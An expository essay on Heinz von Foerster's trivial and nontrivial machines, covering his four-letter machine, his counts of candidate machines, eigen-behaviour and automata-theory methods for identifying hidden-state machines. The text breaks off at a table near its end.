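# Trivial and Nontrivial Machines: Heinz von Foerster on Systems Whose Behaviour Depends on Their History

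## Machines with and without changing internal states

A trivial machine is a rule that always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a nontrivial machine also depends on an internal state, which changes as the machine runs and carries the effect of past inputs, so the same input can give different outputs at different times. Both terms come from Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002), a Viennese physicist who spent most of his career at the University of Illinois and became a central figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He held that people can build nontrivial machines but cannot work out their rules by observing them from outside, and he accused schools of turning unpredictable children into predictable ones.

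Von Foerster (1972), in *Perception of the future and the future of perception*, used "machine" to refer to the "well-defined functional properties of an abstract entity", whether or not cogwheels and levers embody them. Von Foerster (2003), in his collected essays, *Understanding Understanding*, gave some simple examples. One machine adds 2 to any number, so it turns 5 into 7 and would still do so after a million years on the shelf. Another is the medieval logicians' proposition that all men are mortal, which takes Socrates as input and gives a dead Socrates as output. Cyberneticians commonly used the word in this abstract sense. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, interprets the whole movement as an inquiry into what a machine is, in which mechanical devices are secondary.

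### Von Foerster and his laboratory

Von Foerster studied technical physics in Vienna and did physics research for the Nazi weapons programme during the war. The historian Müller writes in *A Brief History of the BCL* that no militarily useful result of von Foerster's has come to light. He submitted a dissertation at Breslau in 1944 but never received the doctorate, because he could not provide the required proof of "Aryan" descent. After the war he worked half as a technician and half as a radio journalist, and in 1948 he published a small book on memory. It reached the American neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, who invited him to the Macy conferences, the yearly New York meetings where Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and others were developing cybernetics. The group made him editor of its proceedings, partly to improve his English.

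The University of Illinois first hired von Foerster to work on electron tubes. After a sabbatical studying neurophysiology, he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory there on 1 January 1958, funded mainly by the United States Air Force and Navy. The laboratory studied biological processes, above all perception, memory and self-organization, and tried to describe them formally and reproduce them in working hardware. One prototype, the Numarete, used a network of photocells and simulated nerve cells to detect how many objects were in front of it. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who wrote a standard cybernetics textbook, was a professor there from 1961. The teaching-machine pioneer Gordon Pask, the philosopher Gotthard Günther and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana also worked there for a time. After 1969, new legislation restricted military funding to research with military uses,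 and Müller attributes the laboratory's end to the resulting loss of money. It closed when von Foerster retired in 1976.

The distinction between the two kinds of machine first appeared in von Foerster's "Molecular Ethology", a paper on animal memory published in 1970 in a volume on the molecular mechanisms of memory and learning. The cybernetician Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, also takes this paper to be the idea's first appearance, but dates it 1971. On 29 March 1971 von Foerster presented the idea to a general audience in Boulder, Colorado, at the opening of the Conference on World Affairs, and the journal *Instructional Science* printed the address in 1972. *Principles of Self-Organization* (1984) came out of a meeting on management, to which he had felt unsure what he could contribute. In *Lethology*, presented on 26 April 1990 to a seminar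 on knowledge and education at San Martino di Castrozza in Italy, he offered a theory of learning in the face of what nobody can determine, decide or know. "How Recursive Is Communication?", a lecture in honour of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, followed in 1993.

### The definitions

Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *z* for the internal state. A trivial machine is a single function:

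y = f(x)

A nontrivial machine needs two. One gives the present output, and the other gives the state in which the machine will meet its next input, written z′:

y = f(x, z)
z′ = g(x, z)

"Molecular Ethology" has these equations with slightly different letters. Von Foerster took them from the mathematical theory of finite-state machines, which have a finite number of possible inputs, outputs and internal states. A transition table can therefore describe the whole machine by listing the output and next state for every combination of input and current state. He chose this formalism because it links what an experimenter can see, stimulus and response, to what goes on inside, and because it leaves open what the "machine" is, so the same equations may describe an animal, a single nerve cell or a molecule.

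A lamp with a push button is about the smallest nontrivial machine. It has one input, a press, and two internal states, off and on. A press in the off state gives light and moves the lamp to on, and a press in the on state gives darkness and moves it back. Starting from off, repeated presses therefore give light, then dark, then light. Each state taken alone, though, is a trivial machine, with the rule "press gives light" in the off state and "press gives dark" in the on state. Von Foerster made the general point that whenever the internal state *z* changes, the machine becomes a different trivial machine.

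A machine with internal states is still trivial if those states never change or don't affect its output. A doorbell with a hidden counter that advances at every ring is trivial because it makes the same sound whatever the count.

Von Foerster's favourite example was his car. One morning he turns the starter key and nothing happens. The car has changed its internal state, perhaps by using up its petrol, and has, in his words, "revealed for a moment its true nature of being a non-trivial machine". He told the story to show how much people want their possessions to be trivial, and he remarked that all the machines we buy are, hopefully, trivial ones. The lamp is a small objection to that remark, because its owner bought a nontrivial machine on purpose and finds it entirely dependable.

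The car also shows that the label depends on what counts as input. The car is nontrivial if the only input is the turn of the key, but if the fuel gauge reading is also part of the input, the car is again a fixed function as far as petrol is concerned. Von Foerster saw a related difficulty with animals, which, unlike machines, may ignore what the experimenter intends as a stimulus. He liked to tell of a Polish psychologist who repeated Pavlov's experiment, in which a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell, but secretly removed the clapper. When the assistant stepped forward and swung the silent bell, the dog still salivated, so its input was not the ringing.

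A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, as the equation y = f(x) requires. Von Foerster's 1971 address defined it by a "one-to-one relationship" between input and output, which is too narrow, because one-to-one strictly means that no two inputs share an output. A machine that gives "odd" or "even" for any whole number has the same output for many inputs, but it is still trivial. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, the strict reading allows 24 trivial machines and the equation allows 256.

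### A fixed function of the whole history

The two equations hide a simple fact about nontrivial machines. Start one in state z₁ and give it the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃. The first output is f(x₁, z₁). The machine is now in state g(x₁, z₁), so the second output is f(x₂, g(x₁, z₁)), and the third is f(x₃, g(x₂, g(x₁, z₁))). At every step the internal state drops out, and what remains is a formula in the inputs received so far and the starting state. For any deterministic nontrivial machine, then, there is a fixed function F such that

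yₜ = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

once the starting state is settled. For a lamp that begins dark, F is short: there is light exactly when the number of presses, counting the latest, is odd. Described in this way the lamp does the same thing for the same input every time, provided that "input" means its whole history. Nothing about the rule changes as the machine runs. Only *z* changes, and *f* and *g* stay as they were.

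Von Foerster derived a related formula differently. He assumed that the input and output together determine the internal state, as they do for the lamp, where light means on. He could then replace the state with past inputs and one past output. The assumption fails whenever two states give the same output for the same input, but the forward unrolling above does not need it. He also pointed out that his formula does not uniquely determine the machine. For example, a lamp with four internal states in a ring, alternating between light and dark, would respond to any sequence of presses just as the two-state lamp does.

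Von Foerster warned against concluding that such a machine remembers its past. Its state is at best a token of the past. Three presses leave the lamp in the same state as 301, and nothing in the lamp shows which happened. He made the same point with a machine that works on ordinary numbers, where each output is a fixed fraction of the last one plus a multiple of the latest input. If each output is half the last one plus the latest input, starting from 0, then the inputs 2 and then 0 end in the output 1, and so do the inputs 0 and then 1. The history is, in his phrase, "integrated out". The output depends on the whole history, but the machine keeps only as much of that history as affects what it will do next.

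### Deterministic, predictable, identifiable

Determinism, predictability and identifiability are easily confused. A machine is deterministic if each input in each state has exactly one output and one next state. It is predictable to an observer who can tell the next output in advance. It is identifiable if someone can recover its transition table from inputs and outputs alone, apart from differences that could never affect the outputs, such as the lamp's extra states. Determinism depends only on the machine's rule, while predictability also depends on what the observer knows, and identifiability on what experiments the observer can make.

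A worked example in "Molecular Ethology" distinguishes the three. An animal repeatedly reaches the fork of a Y-shaped maze, where the left arm gives an electric shock and the right arm gives food. Von Foerster modelled the animal as a machine with eight internal states and one survival rule: stay in the same state after food, and move to the next state after a shock.

| Internal state | Turn at the fork | State after food | State after a shock |
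|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | left | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | left | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | left | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | right | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | right | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | right | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | right | 8 | 1 |

Nothing in the table is random, so the animal is deterministic. Yet an observer who has the table but does not know the starting state can only give probabilities. The animal turns right in four of the eight states, so the probability of a right turn on the first run is 4/8. By the second run, an animal that began in state 4 has moved to state 5, and the probability is 5/8. It rises to 6/8 and then 7/8 on the next two runs, and from the fifth run the animal always turns right. Psychologists of the day who worked with statistical theories of learning treated such rising probabilities as a first principle. Von Foerster held that they followed from the internal states, and that theorists needed probability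 because they had left those states out.

From the fifth run on, the animal is predictable even to an observer who has never seen the table and has only watched it turn right thirty times. But the observer has not identified the machine, because those turns don't show which state it is in. If the animal now gets a single shock in the right arm, it will keep turning right if it was in state 5, 6 or 7, but will turn left on the next run if it was in state 8. Von Foerster wrote that the animal had by then become a trivial machine, but this is true only as long as it keeps finding food on the right, because the table still includes its responses to shock.

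An observer in the stranger's position faces what engineers call a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs one can record but whose inside is hidden. Glanville treats the nontrivial machine as a variant of the black box and concludes that an observer whose model predicts well can never be certain that the behaviour will not one day change. Whether a machine is nontrivial depends on its rule, not on whether the observer can see inside, so a trivial machine can be a black box too. The observer can work out a trivial machine's rule by trying every input once.

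In the 1993 lecture, von Foerster listed four properties for each kind of machine. Trivial machines are synthetically determined (the builder fixes the rule), independent of the past, analytically determinable (his term for identifiable) and predictable. Nontrivial machines are synthetically determined, dependent on the past and unpredictable, and the English text also lists them as "analytically determinable". That must be a slip, since on the next page Ashby's graduate students stay up all night failing to work out a small nontrivial machine, and von Foerster tells them it cannot be done. Only the first two properties of nontrivial machines follow from the equations. The lamp is nontrivial, but anyone who has pressed its button a few times can predict it and write out its table. Unpredictability and unidentifiability are claims about what observers can achieve, which von Foerster defended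 with arithmetic.

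## Von Foerster's case that nontrivial machines cannot be worked out from outside

Von Foerster's arithmetic concerns a small machine he made up for *Lethology*, his 1990 address. It takes in one of the letters A, B, C or D and gives out one of the same four. He called it an "anagrammor" and asked his listeners to think of it as a miniature universe, with the incoming letters as causes, the outgoing letters as effects and the rule connecting them as a law of nature. He granted that anyone who has the machine's transition table can easily work out any sequence, but his claim was about an observer who has only the letters.

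### The four-letter machine

There are 24 rules for turning the four letters into four letters if no two letters may share an output. Von Foerster numbered them and picked four to serve as the machine's internal states. Rule #10 turns A, B, C, D into B, C, D, A; rule #17 turns them into C, D, A, B; rule #19 into D, A, B, C; and rule #24 into D, C, B, A. The machine is trivial as long as it stays with one rule, but each letter it receives also determines which rule it applies to the next. In the table below, each entry gives the output and then the next rule.

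| Rule in force | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | B, #10 | C, #17 | D, #19 | A, #24 |
| #17 | C, #17 | D, #19 | A, #24 | B, #10 |
| #19 | D, #19 | A, #24 | B, #10 | C, #17 |
| #24 | D, #24 | C, #10 | B, #17 | A, #19 |

The printed version has a row for each input and labels the first row B, but his worked examples show that it belongs to A. If we number the letters 0 to 3, starting with A, and the four rules 0 to 3, the next rule's number is the sum of the letter's number and the current rule's number, less 4 if the sum reaches 4. Since A is 0, it never changes the rule.

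Now start the machine at rule #10 and give it the alphabet twice.

| Input | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | #10 | #10 | #17 | #24 | #19 | #19 | #24 | #17 |
| Output | B | C | A | A | D | A | B | B |

After the first pass, a stranger who sees only the letters would write down that A gives B, B gives C, C gives A and D gives A. If the machine were trivial, those four tests would be enough to work it out. On the second pass all four answers are different. On the third pass the original answers come back, because the eighth letter has returned the machine to rule #10, and the two sets then alternate as long as he keeps to alphabetical order. By then he may well believe he has the rule. But the two passes use only eight of the sixteen entries in the table, and he will meet the others if he changes the order. A stranger who sends nothing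 but A does worse, since he gets B every time and has no reason to think the machine is nontrivial.

The best part of von Foerster's case does not depend on large numbers. Unlike a trivial machine, a nontrivial machine may change when it is tested. The observer also cannot see which state produced an answer, so he can't simply ask the same question again under the same conditions.

### Counting the candidates

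Von Foerster himself put most of the weight on numbers. Suppose a machine has X possible inputs, Y possible outputs and S internal states. Its output table then has S × X entries, one for each input in each state, and each entry can be any of the Y outputs. The number of ways to fill in the table is therefore

N = Y^(S·X)

With four letters, X and Y are both 4. Von Foerster worked out three cases, which differ in what the observer already knows. In the easiest, the observer knows that there are exactly four rules. In the next, the observer knows only that different inputs never share an output, which leaves 24 possible rules, and von Foerster allows the machine one state for each. In the hardest, the observer doesn't know even that, so there are 256 possible rules and 256 states. The last column shows how long a computer would take if it could test a million candidate machines every second.

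| Internal states | Formula | Candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4^16 | 4,294,967,296 | 72 minutes |
| 24 | 4^96 | 6.3 × 10^57 | 2 × 10^44 years |
| 256 | 4^1024 | 3.2 × 10^616 | 10^603 years |

Von Foerster estimated that the four-state case would take the computer an hour and a quarter. For the 24-state case, he estimated that it could test about thirty trillion machines a year, and he took the universe to be at most 20 billion years old. A computer running since the beginning of time would have tested about one in every 10^34 candidates. A computer a billion times faster would have tested only about one in 10^25. He called such problems "transcomputational", which he translated for his audience as "it can't be done!"

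Von Foerster printed his last figure as 5 × 10^616, but the formula gives 3.2 × 10^616. In his 1993 lecture for Luhmann, he rounded the same quantity to 10^620, about three thousand times too large. Neither error affects his argument, because the search would be infeasible whether it took 10^603 or 10^606 years.

Von Foerster had earlier used the word "trans-computational" in a different sense. In "Disorder/Order", a talk published in 1984, he proposed measuring the complexity of an arrangement by the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from a short description. If the arrangement is a human being and the description starts from molecules, he called the number of steps "trans-computational" because the universe has not existed long enough to complete them, though he gave no figure. In that case the rules are known, but running them takes too many steps. In 1990 and 1993 he used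 the word for the difficulty of working out an unknown rule from behaviour. Only this later use supports the claim that nontrivial machines are analytically indeterminable, and only there did he offer arithmetic.

### What the formula leaves out

A more serious slip is that the formula Y^(S·X) counts the possible output tables but not the next-state tables. Von Foerster had counted both twenty years earlier, in "Molecular Ethology". His smallest example there, a machine with one two-valued input, one two-valued output and four internal states, has 256 possible output tables and 65,536 possible next-state tables.

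The omission is odd for this machine in particular, because its internal states are the rules. An observer who knows the four rules has the whole output table but not the program that chooses the next rule. The number of possible programs is S^(S·X). With four states and four letters this also comes to 4^16, so von Foerster's 4,294,967,296 is right by coincidence. With 24 states it is 24^96, or about 3 × 10^132 instead of 6.3 × 10^57, and with 256 states it is about 10^2466.

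If the observer knows that there are four states but not which rules they follow, he needs both tables, and there are 4^16 × 4^16 possible pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19. Some pairs describe the same machine with its states numbered differently, which an outside observer cannot detect. Four states can be numbered in 24 ways, so dividing by 24 gives roughly the number of distinct machines. The search then takes roughly 24,000 years, so von Foerster's mistaken figure of an hour and a quarter understated his case.

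In his 1993 lecture, von Foerster held that a four-letter machine cannot have more than 256 internal states that matter. "Molecular Ethology" gives the reason. Each state stands for a rule from inputs to outputs, and there are only 256 such rules, so a 257th state would repeat one and be "redundant or at least indistinguishable". But two states can follow the same rule now and lead to different behaviour later. The animal in the Y-maze, from the same paper, is a counterexample. It turns left at the fork in states 1 to 4, but an animal in state 4 will turn right after a single shock, while an animal in state 1 needs four. An experimenter can therefore tell these states apart by counting shocks.

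Without a limit on the number of internal states, a machine with four letters may have a thousand states, or a million, all of which eventually affect its behaviour. An observer who has no such limit faces an endless list of candidate machines, and this supports von Foerster's case more than any of the numbers he published.

### Long lists and hard problems

A long list of candidates doesn't by itself make a machine hard to identify, as von Foerster's own examples show. He told the audience at Luhmann's celebration that as a boy he wrote to his girlfriend in a code that swapped one letter for another, so that their parents could not read the messages. Such codes, he said, are very easy to solve. A machine that replaces each of the 26 letters of the alphabet with some fixed letter is trivial by definition. There are 26^26 such machines, about 6 × 10^36, and a computer testing a million of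 them a second would need some 10^23 years. By the standard of *Lethology* the problem is transcomputational, but anyone with access to the machine can solve it with 26 keystrokes, one for each letter.

The keystrokes work because each answer rules out most of the remaining candidates. If the machine turns A into Q, that eliminates every candidate that turns A into anything else, which is 25 out of every 26. Nobody identifies a trivial machine by checking the candidates one by one, and von Foerster gave no reason why the observer of a nontrivial machine should have to. His count of candidates measures how much work the worst available method would take.

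Von Foerster needed to argue that observations of a nontrivial machine do not eliminate candidates as they do for a trivial one, and the hidden states supply part of that argument. When the four-letter machine turns A into D, the observer learns only about the state it was in at that moment. It might have been following rule #19 or rule #24, both of which turn A into D, and the observer needs further letters to find out which. By then the machine may have changed state. Each answer therefore gives the observer less information than it would with a trivial machine, but it still gives some. Whether enough well-chosen inputs can make up for the loss is a question about experiments, and counting candidates cannot settle it.

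Instead of such an argument, the Luhmann lecture gives an anecdote about Ashby's graduate students, who sat up all night trying to work out a small nontrivial machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. According to von Foerster, Ashby told them the next day that there were 10^126 possibilities, a number that is hard to account for. Von Foerster's formula gives 4.3 × 10^9 for a machine of that size, and counting both tables gives 1.8 × 10^19. A few sentences later he speaks of 24 states instead of four, but that gives 6.3 × 10^57 for the outputs alone and about 2 × 10^190 for both tables. Perhaps the machine was more complicated than he remembered. In any case, the failure of a few tired students in one night shows that the task is hard by hand, but it is weak evidence that nobody could do it.

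### From "for all practical reasons" to "in principle"

Von Foerster's claim grew stronger over the years, though not always because he had a new argument. "Molecular Ethology" already contains the enormous numbers, but in 1970 he used them to marvel at how much variety small machines allow. He suggested that even at the molecular level there is more than enough variety to account for the many forms of living things. His claim about prediction was modest. He held that the outputs are unpredictable as long as nobody has specified the internal states, and that a closed system whose starting values are known is completely predictable.

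In 1971 von Foerster told his audience in Boulder that nontrivial machines are deterministic but "for all practical reasons" unpredictable, since the same input will most likely give a different output later. This claim is about what an ordinary observer can expect, and "most likely" allows exceptions such as the lamp.

By 1990 von Foerster had dropped the qualifications. After showing that the search was transcomputational, he imagined an optimist hoping for better computers or better theory, and answered that the hope is unfounded. He said that some machine configurations cannot be identified by any finite sequence of experiments, and so "the machine identification problem is in principle unsolvable!" For this he cited *Introduction to the Theory of Finite State Machines*, a 1962 textbook by the engineer Arthur Gill. In his next sentence he declared nontrivial machines in general to be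 analytically undeterminable.

The scope of the claim changes twice in those few lines. The claim that *some* machines cannot be identified by any finite experiment is mathematical, and automata theorists had proved results of that kind under stated conditions about what the observer knows beforehand. Those results imply that no method identifies every machine, but some machines can still be identified, such as the push-button lamp by anyone who knows that it has only two states. Impossibility in principle also differs from having a very large number of candidates to search. The number of candidates is finite in each of von Foerster's three cases, so a long enough search would end. If identification still fails then, there must be another reason, such as two different machines giving the same answers to every experiment the observer can make.

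In 1993 von Foerster kept the two claims apart more carefully. He said he would not demonstrate that the analytical problem, his name for identification, is unsolvable in principle. He would show only what he called an easier version, that all the time in the universe and all the taxes in the world would not be enough to solve it for even fairly simple machines. But he also said that the problem has other names in other sciences, and gave the halting problem in computer science as one example.

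The comparison with the halting problem does not hold. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no general method can do this. Even someone who can read the program cannot always decide, because it may use unlimited memory. A nontrivial machine has finite memory, but its program is hidden from the observer. If he had the program and the machine ran without further input, he could settle every question about its future by running it until some combination of letter and rule came up again.

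The same lecture broadens another claim, from a 1945 paper by the neuropsychiatrist McCulloch about creatures that prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A. McCulloch wrote that a nervous system of six nerve cells is enough to make an organism "unpredictable from any theory founded on a scale of values". Von Foerster read this sentence aloud, then paraphrased it as saying that a system of six neurons is, within existing theories, unpredictable in principle. McCulloch's claim covers only theories that rank the options on a scale. No ranking of A, B and C can reproduce those preferences, because each would have to rank above itself, but an observer who has noted all three preferences can predict every choice between two of them.

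### Feeding the machine its own output

In *Lethology*, von Foerster asked what anyone can know about a nontrivial machine if its inner workings cannot be determined from outside. His answer was to feed each output back in as the next input and watch what the machine settles into. He called the stable or repeating pattern that results an eigen-behaviour, from the German *eigen*, "own".

The simplest examples come from arithmetic. In a paper for the psychologist Jean Piaget's eightieth birthday in 1976, von Foerster took the operation "divide by two and add one". Repeating it from 4 gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 2. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, also approaching 2. The operation leaves 2 unchanged, so 2 is its eigenvalue.

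Another example in that paper is the sentence "This sentence has … letters", which is true with either "thirty-one" or "thirty-three" in the gap. Von Foerster correctly reported that no number works for "This sentence is composed of … letters", but a closed loop with no fixed value can still settle into a cycle. With "thirty-nine" the sentence has 41 letters, and with "forty-one" it has 39, so anyone who keeps correcting it will go back and forth between the two.

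The four-letter machine settles into a cycle too. Begin with the letter A at rule #10, which von Foerster wrote as A/10. The table gives B and keeps rule #10, so the next step is B/10, and after that come

C/17, A/24, D/24, A/19, D/19, C/17, …

From C/17 on, the machine repeats C, A, D, A, D forever. Von Foerster tried another start, C/24, and reached the same cycle. He left it to "the curious among you" to find out whether CADAD is the machine's only stable pattern.

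Four letters and four rules make sixteen possible starting points, all of which lead to the cycle. The next table shows how many steps each one takes to reach it, with zero for those already on it.

| Starting letter | Rule #10 | Rule #17 | Rule #19 | Rule #24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every start leads to CADAD, and none takes more than two steps. (Von Foerster counted three from C/24, because he began the cycle at its letter C, but the machine has already joined the cycle at the D before it.)

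An observer of the closed machine can thus predict it perfectly after a few letters without having identified it. The cycle uses only five of the sixteen entries in the transition table. Each of the other eleven could hold any of four outputs and any of four next rules, so about 17.6 trillion four-state tables contain the same five entries and produce the same endless CADAD. In the Luhmann lecture, von Foerster illustrated the general point with square roots. Repeatedly taking the square root of a positive number leads to 1, but so does repeatedly taking the fourth or hundredth root, so someone who sees only the 1 cannot tell which operation produced it.

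In *Lethology* he went further and said that the machine's inner workings "will remain an unknowable for ever" to those who do not already know them. That is true of a spectator who can only watch the loop. An experimenter who can break the loop and put in a letter he chooses can learn more, because he can send the machine to entries that the cycle never visits.

### From cycles to customs

The four-letter machine must end in a cycle. Because the machine is closed, its only input is its own last output, so its present letter and rule completely determine what comes next. There are sixteen combinations of letter and rule, so within sixteen steps the machine must return to a combination it has already been in and then repeat what it did before. The same argument applies to any deterministic machine with a finite number of combinations, fixed tables and no outside input.

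The result depends on the machine being finite. A machine that adds 1 to a whole number and feeds the answer back to itself counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never repeats. Von Foerster was clear about this in 1970, when he noted that a pair of machines working on unlimited, continuous quantities may oscillate, die out or explode, and that such an explosion is impossible in a finite-state machine. Later he was less careful. *Lethology* states that any closed system operating on its own results will sooner or later converge to a stable behaviour, but a few lines on it states that some such systems become chaotic and never settle. In his 1993 lecture he presented a "closure theorem", in a version he credited to the biologist Francisco Varela and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, which states that eigen-behaviours arise in *every* operationally closed system, though he had already told the same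 audience about systems that never repeat a value.

Von Foerster applied the theorem in three steps. First, he stated without proof that any closed network of nontrivial machines, however large, can be treated as a single nontrivial machine operating on itself. This is correct for finite deterministic machines, since the state of the whole is the list of the states of the parts and any messages passing between them. Second, he inferred from this that the network will settle into an eigen-behaviour. Third, he took the machines to be people, whose eigen-behaviour appears in the language they speak, the objects they name, and the customs and rituals they keep. He himself wondered whether to call this step a leap. In 1993 he gave more everyday examples. Two members of one culture greet each other with a handshake and two members of another with a bow, and people say "Hi, y'all" in the south of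 a region and "Hello there" in the north.

The inference to the network is sound for finite machines but shows much less than it seems to, because a network that must eventually repeat itself may take extremely long to do so. For example, a hundred push-button lamps could be set in a row so that each one presses the next one's button whenever it goes dark. If the first lamp also presses its own button once a second, the row is a closed network of a hundred of the smallest possible nontrivial machines. It goes through 2^100 patterns before it repeats one, which takes about 4 × 10^22 years, so nobody will ever see it settle even though the theorem applies to it.

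People do not meet the conditions of the proof. They receive input from outside, such as weather, strangers and newborn children. Their tables also change, if von Foerster's *Lethology* is right that the number of internal states grows when someone learns. A machine that keeps gaining states can run forever without returning to an old one. An eigen-behaviour in the proven sense is also an exact repetition, while languages and customs change over the centuries without returning to their earlier forms. Customs may well arise because people keep adjusting to one another until their responses fit. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs evidence about societies, which the four-letter machine does not provide.

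Von Foerster's best support for this part of his thinking is an observation that does not depend on the theorem. He told the guests at Luhmann's colloquium that nobody knows how the brain works, yet they had all arrived promptly at nine o'clock to hear the speakers. He attributed this to the recursive way in which people deal with one another. Whatever the explanation, the organisers had predicted the behaviour of their guests, all of them nontrivial machines, without identifying the rules that governed any of them.

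## The case that a hidden-state machine can be identified, given the right conditions

An experimenter can work out the whole transition table of von Foerster's four-letter machine in 34 runs of at most three letters each. The experimenter must know beforehand that the machine has at most four internal states (a state bound) and must have a reliable way of returning it to its starting state before each run (a reset). Automata theorists had this method by the 1970s. They had also proved that identification is impossible under other conditions, so their work partly supports von Foerster. Much of it concerns how much harder identification becomes when each condition is missing.

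### Why counting candidates misleads

Suppose an observer could put von Foerster's 256-state machine into any state and see which state it entered next. The table has 256 rows of four entries, so 1,024 readings would fill it, which would take about a thousandth of a second at a million readings a second. Von Foerster's computer could never get through the list of candidates for this same machine. As with his boyhood letter code, each reading eliminates most of the list. Here it eliminates three quarters of the output tables still possible, so 1,024 readings reduce 4^1024 tables to one. The work grows with the exponent, 1,024, but von Foerster was impressed by the size of 4^1024 itself.

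In reality the observer cannot set or see the states, so he learns less from each letter. The same reasoning still gives a minimum number of letters. A reply with four possible values can at best cut the list of candidate machines to a quarter, so no method is guaranteed to identify a machine with four letters and four states in fewer than about thirty letters. Hidden states may raise the number needed well above this minimum, and the theory of experiments on automata is largely about how much.

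### What Moore proved

Edward Moore, an American mathematician at Bell Laboratories, founded that theory in 1956 with *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His observer experiments on a black box, with either one copy of the machine or several identical copies in the same starting state. Having several copies is equivalent to having a reset, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Automata, experiments with*.

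One of Moore's theorems comes close to von Foerster's intuition that testing a nontrivial machine disturbs it. Even with the full table, an observer who has only one copy of the machine may be unable to find out which state it started in. A machine with three states and two letters shows why.

| State | Reply to A | State after A | Reply to B | State after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | 1 | light | 1 |
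| 2 | dark | 2 | light | 1 |
| 3 | dark | 2 | dark | 3 |

Any two of these states respond differently to at least one letter. But if the observer begins with A, states 2 and 3 both produce "dark" and lead to state 2, so no later input can separate them. If he begins with B, states 1 and 2 merge in the same way. He therefore can't always determine the starting state, because either first letter can erase the difference that the other would have revealed.

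But he can always find out which state the machine is in now. After A and then B, this machine is in state 1, whichever state it started in. Moore proved that for any machine with *n* states, no two of which behave alike, an experiment of at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 letters determines its final state. For 256 states that is 32,640 letters.

The theorem that matters most for von Foerster applies when no limit is set on the machine's size. After any finite experiment, other machines would have given the same replies, and some further experiment would tell them apart from the real one. Suppose the observer's longest run is three letters. A rival machine could copy von Foerster's for three letters after each reset and then answer A to everything. It needs ten states: one for the start, four for where the original might be after one letter, four for where it might be after two, and one for the permanent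 A. With enough states, a rival could match runs of three million letters too. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026), a paper on learning the rules of black-box systems, gives this as the reason testers settle for guarantees against a limited class of rivals.

Von Foerster, citing Gill, claimed that some machines cannot be identified by any finite experiment. By Moore's theorem, this is true of every machine, including trivial ones, if the observer has no upper bound on the number of internal states. A device that has added 2 to its input in a million tests could still start adding 3 in the next. Von Foerster held that four tests identify a trivial machine with four inputs, but they do so only if the observer already knows the machine is trivial, meaning that it has just one internal state that matters. He gives this observer a state bound of one but gives no bound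 to the observer of a nontrivial machine, then treats the difference in outcome as a difference between the machines.

Moore showed that some finite experiment on a single copy of a machine will identify it if the observer knows how many states, inputs and outputs it has, if it can get from any state to any other, and if no two of its states behave alike. His general upper bound on the length of that experiment is enormous, and later researchers looked for shorter experiments.

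### Von Foerster's machine in 34 runs

The best-known method for machines with a reset is the W-method, which the engineer Chow published in 1978 and the Soviet mathematician Vasilevskii had found some years earlier. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) describe it exactly in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*. The method starts from a candidate table and needs two sets of letter sequences. The *state cover* contains, for every state, a sequence that takes the machine there from the start. The *characterisation set* contains probes, and for any two states at least one probe gets different replies. The tester runs every combination of a sequence from the state cover, at most one further letter, and a probe. If the black box gives the expected replies throughout and has no more states than the candidate, it agrees with the candidate on every input, however long.

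In von Foerster's machine, the letters B, C and D each lead from rule #10 to a different one of the other three rules. A and B together are enough to identify the current rule, but no single letter is, since A produces D under both #19 and #24, and B produces C under both #10 and #24.

| Letters sent after the reset | Reply to A | Reply to B | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | B | C | #10 |
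| B | C | D | #17 |
| C | D | A | #19 |
| D | D | C | #24 |

Each of the four approaches in the table can be used alone or followed by one more letter. That makes 17 different approaches, because some coincide, as nothing followed by B is the same as B. Each approach needs one run ending in A and another ending in B, so there are 34 runs. For example, the experimenter resets the machine, sends B, C, A, and gets the replies C, A, D. He resets it again, sends B, C, B, and gets C, A, C. So after B and C, the machine answers D to A and C to B, as only #24 does. Under rule #17, therefore, the letter C gets the reply A and moves the machine to #24, which fills in one of the sixteen entries.

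These runs exclude every other machine with up to four states. The four approaches in the table get four different pairs of replies, so they must lead to four different states, and a machine with at most four states has no others. Each pair of replies therefore identifies one state, and the remaining runs show the reply and the next state for each combination of state and letter.

Some runs on the list are redundant. For example, a run of B then A also shows everything that a run of B alone would show. If we drop the eight runs that are only the beginnings of longer ones, 26 remain, with 76 letters in total, compared with the lower bound of about thirty.

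A stranger could identify the machine without starting from a candidate table. He does not know in advance that A and B will serve as probes, and he may try others first. But once he has seen four different pairs of replies, he knows that he has met every state and can fill in the rest of the table.

### The price of a loose state bound

If he knows only that the machine has at most five states, the 34 runs no longer suffice. Another machine could match von Foerster's except that it enters a fifth state when it receives C under rule #17. This state behaves like #24, except that it answers C with A instead of B. Among the 34 runs, only B, C, A and B, C, B reach the fifth state, and both get the same replies as they would from von Foerster's machine. The run B, C, C would expose the difference, but it isn't one of the 34.

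According to Kocsis and colleagues, to exclude rivals with up to *k* more states than the candidate, the tester must insert up to *k* + 1 arbitrary letters between approach and probe. With an alphabet of four, each additional state the tester allows for multiplies the number of runs by about four. The next table shows the result for von Foerster's machine, which has four states throughout; only the tester's knowledge changes.

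| Most states the machine might have | Runs needed | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | instant |
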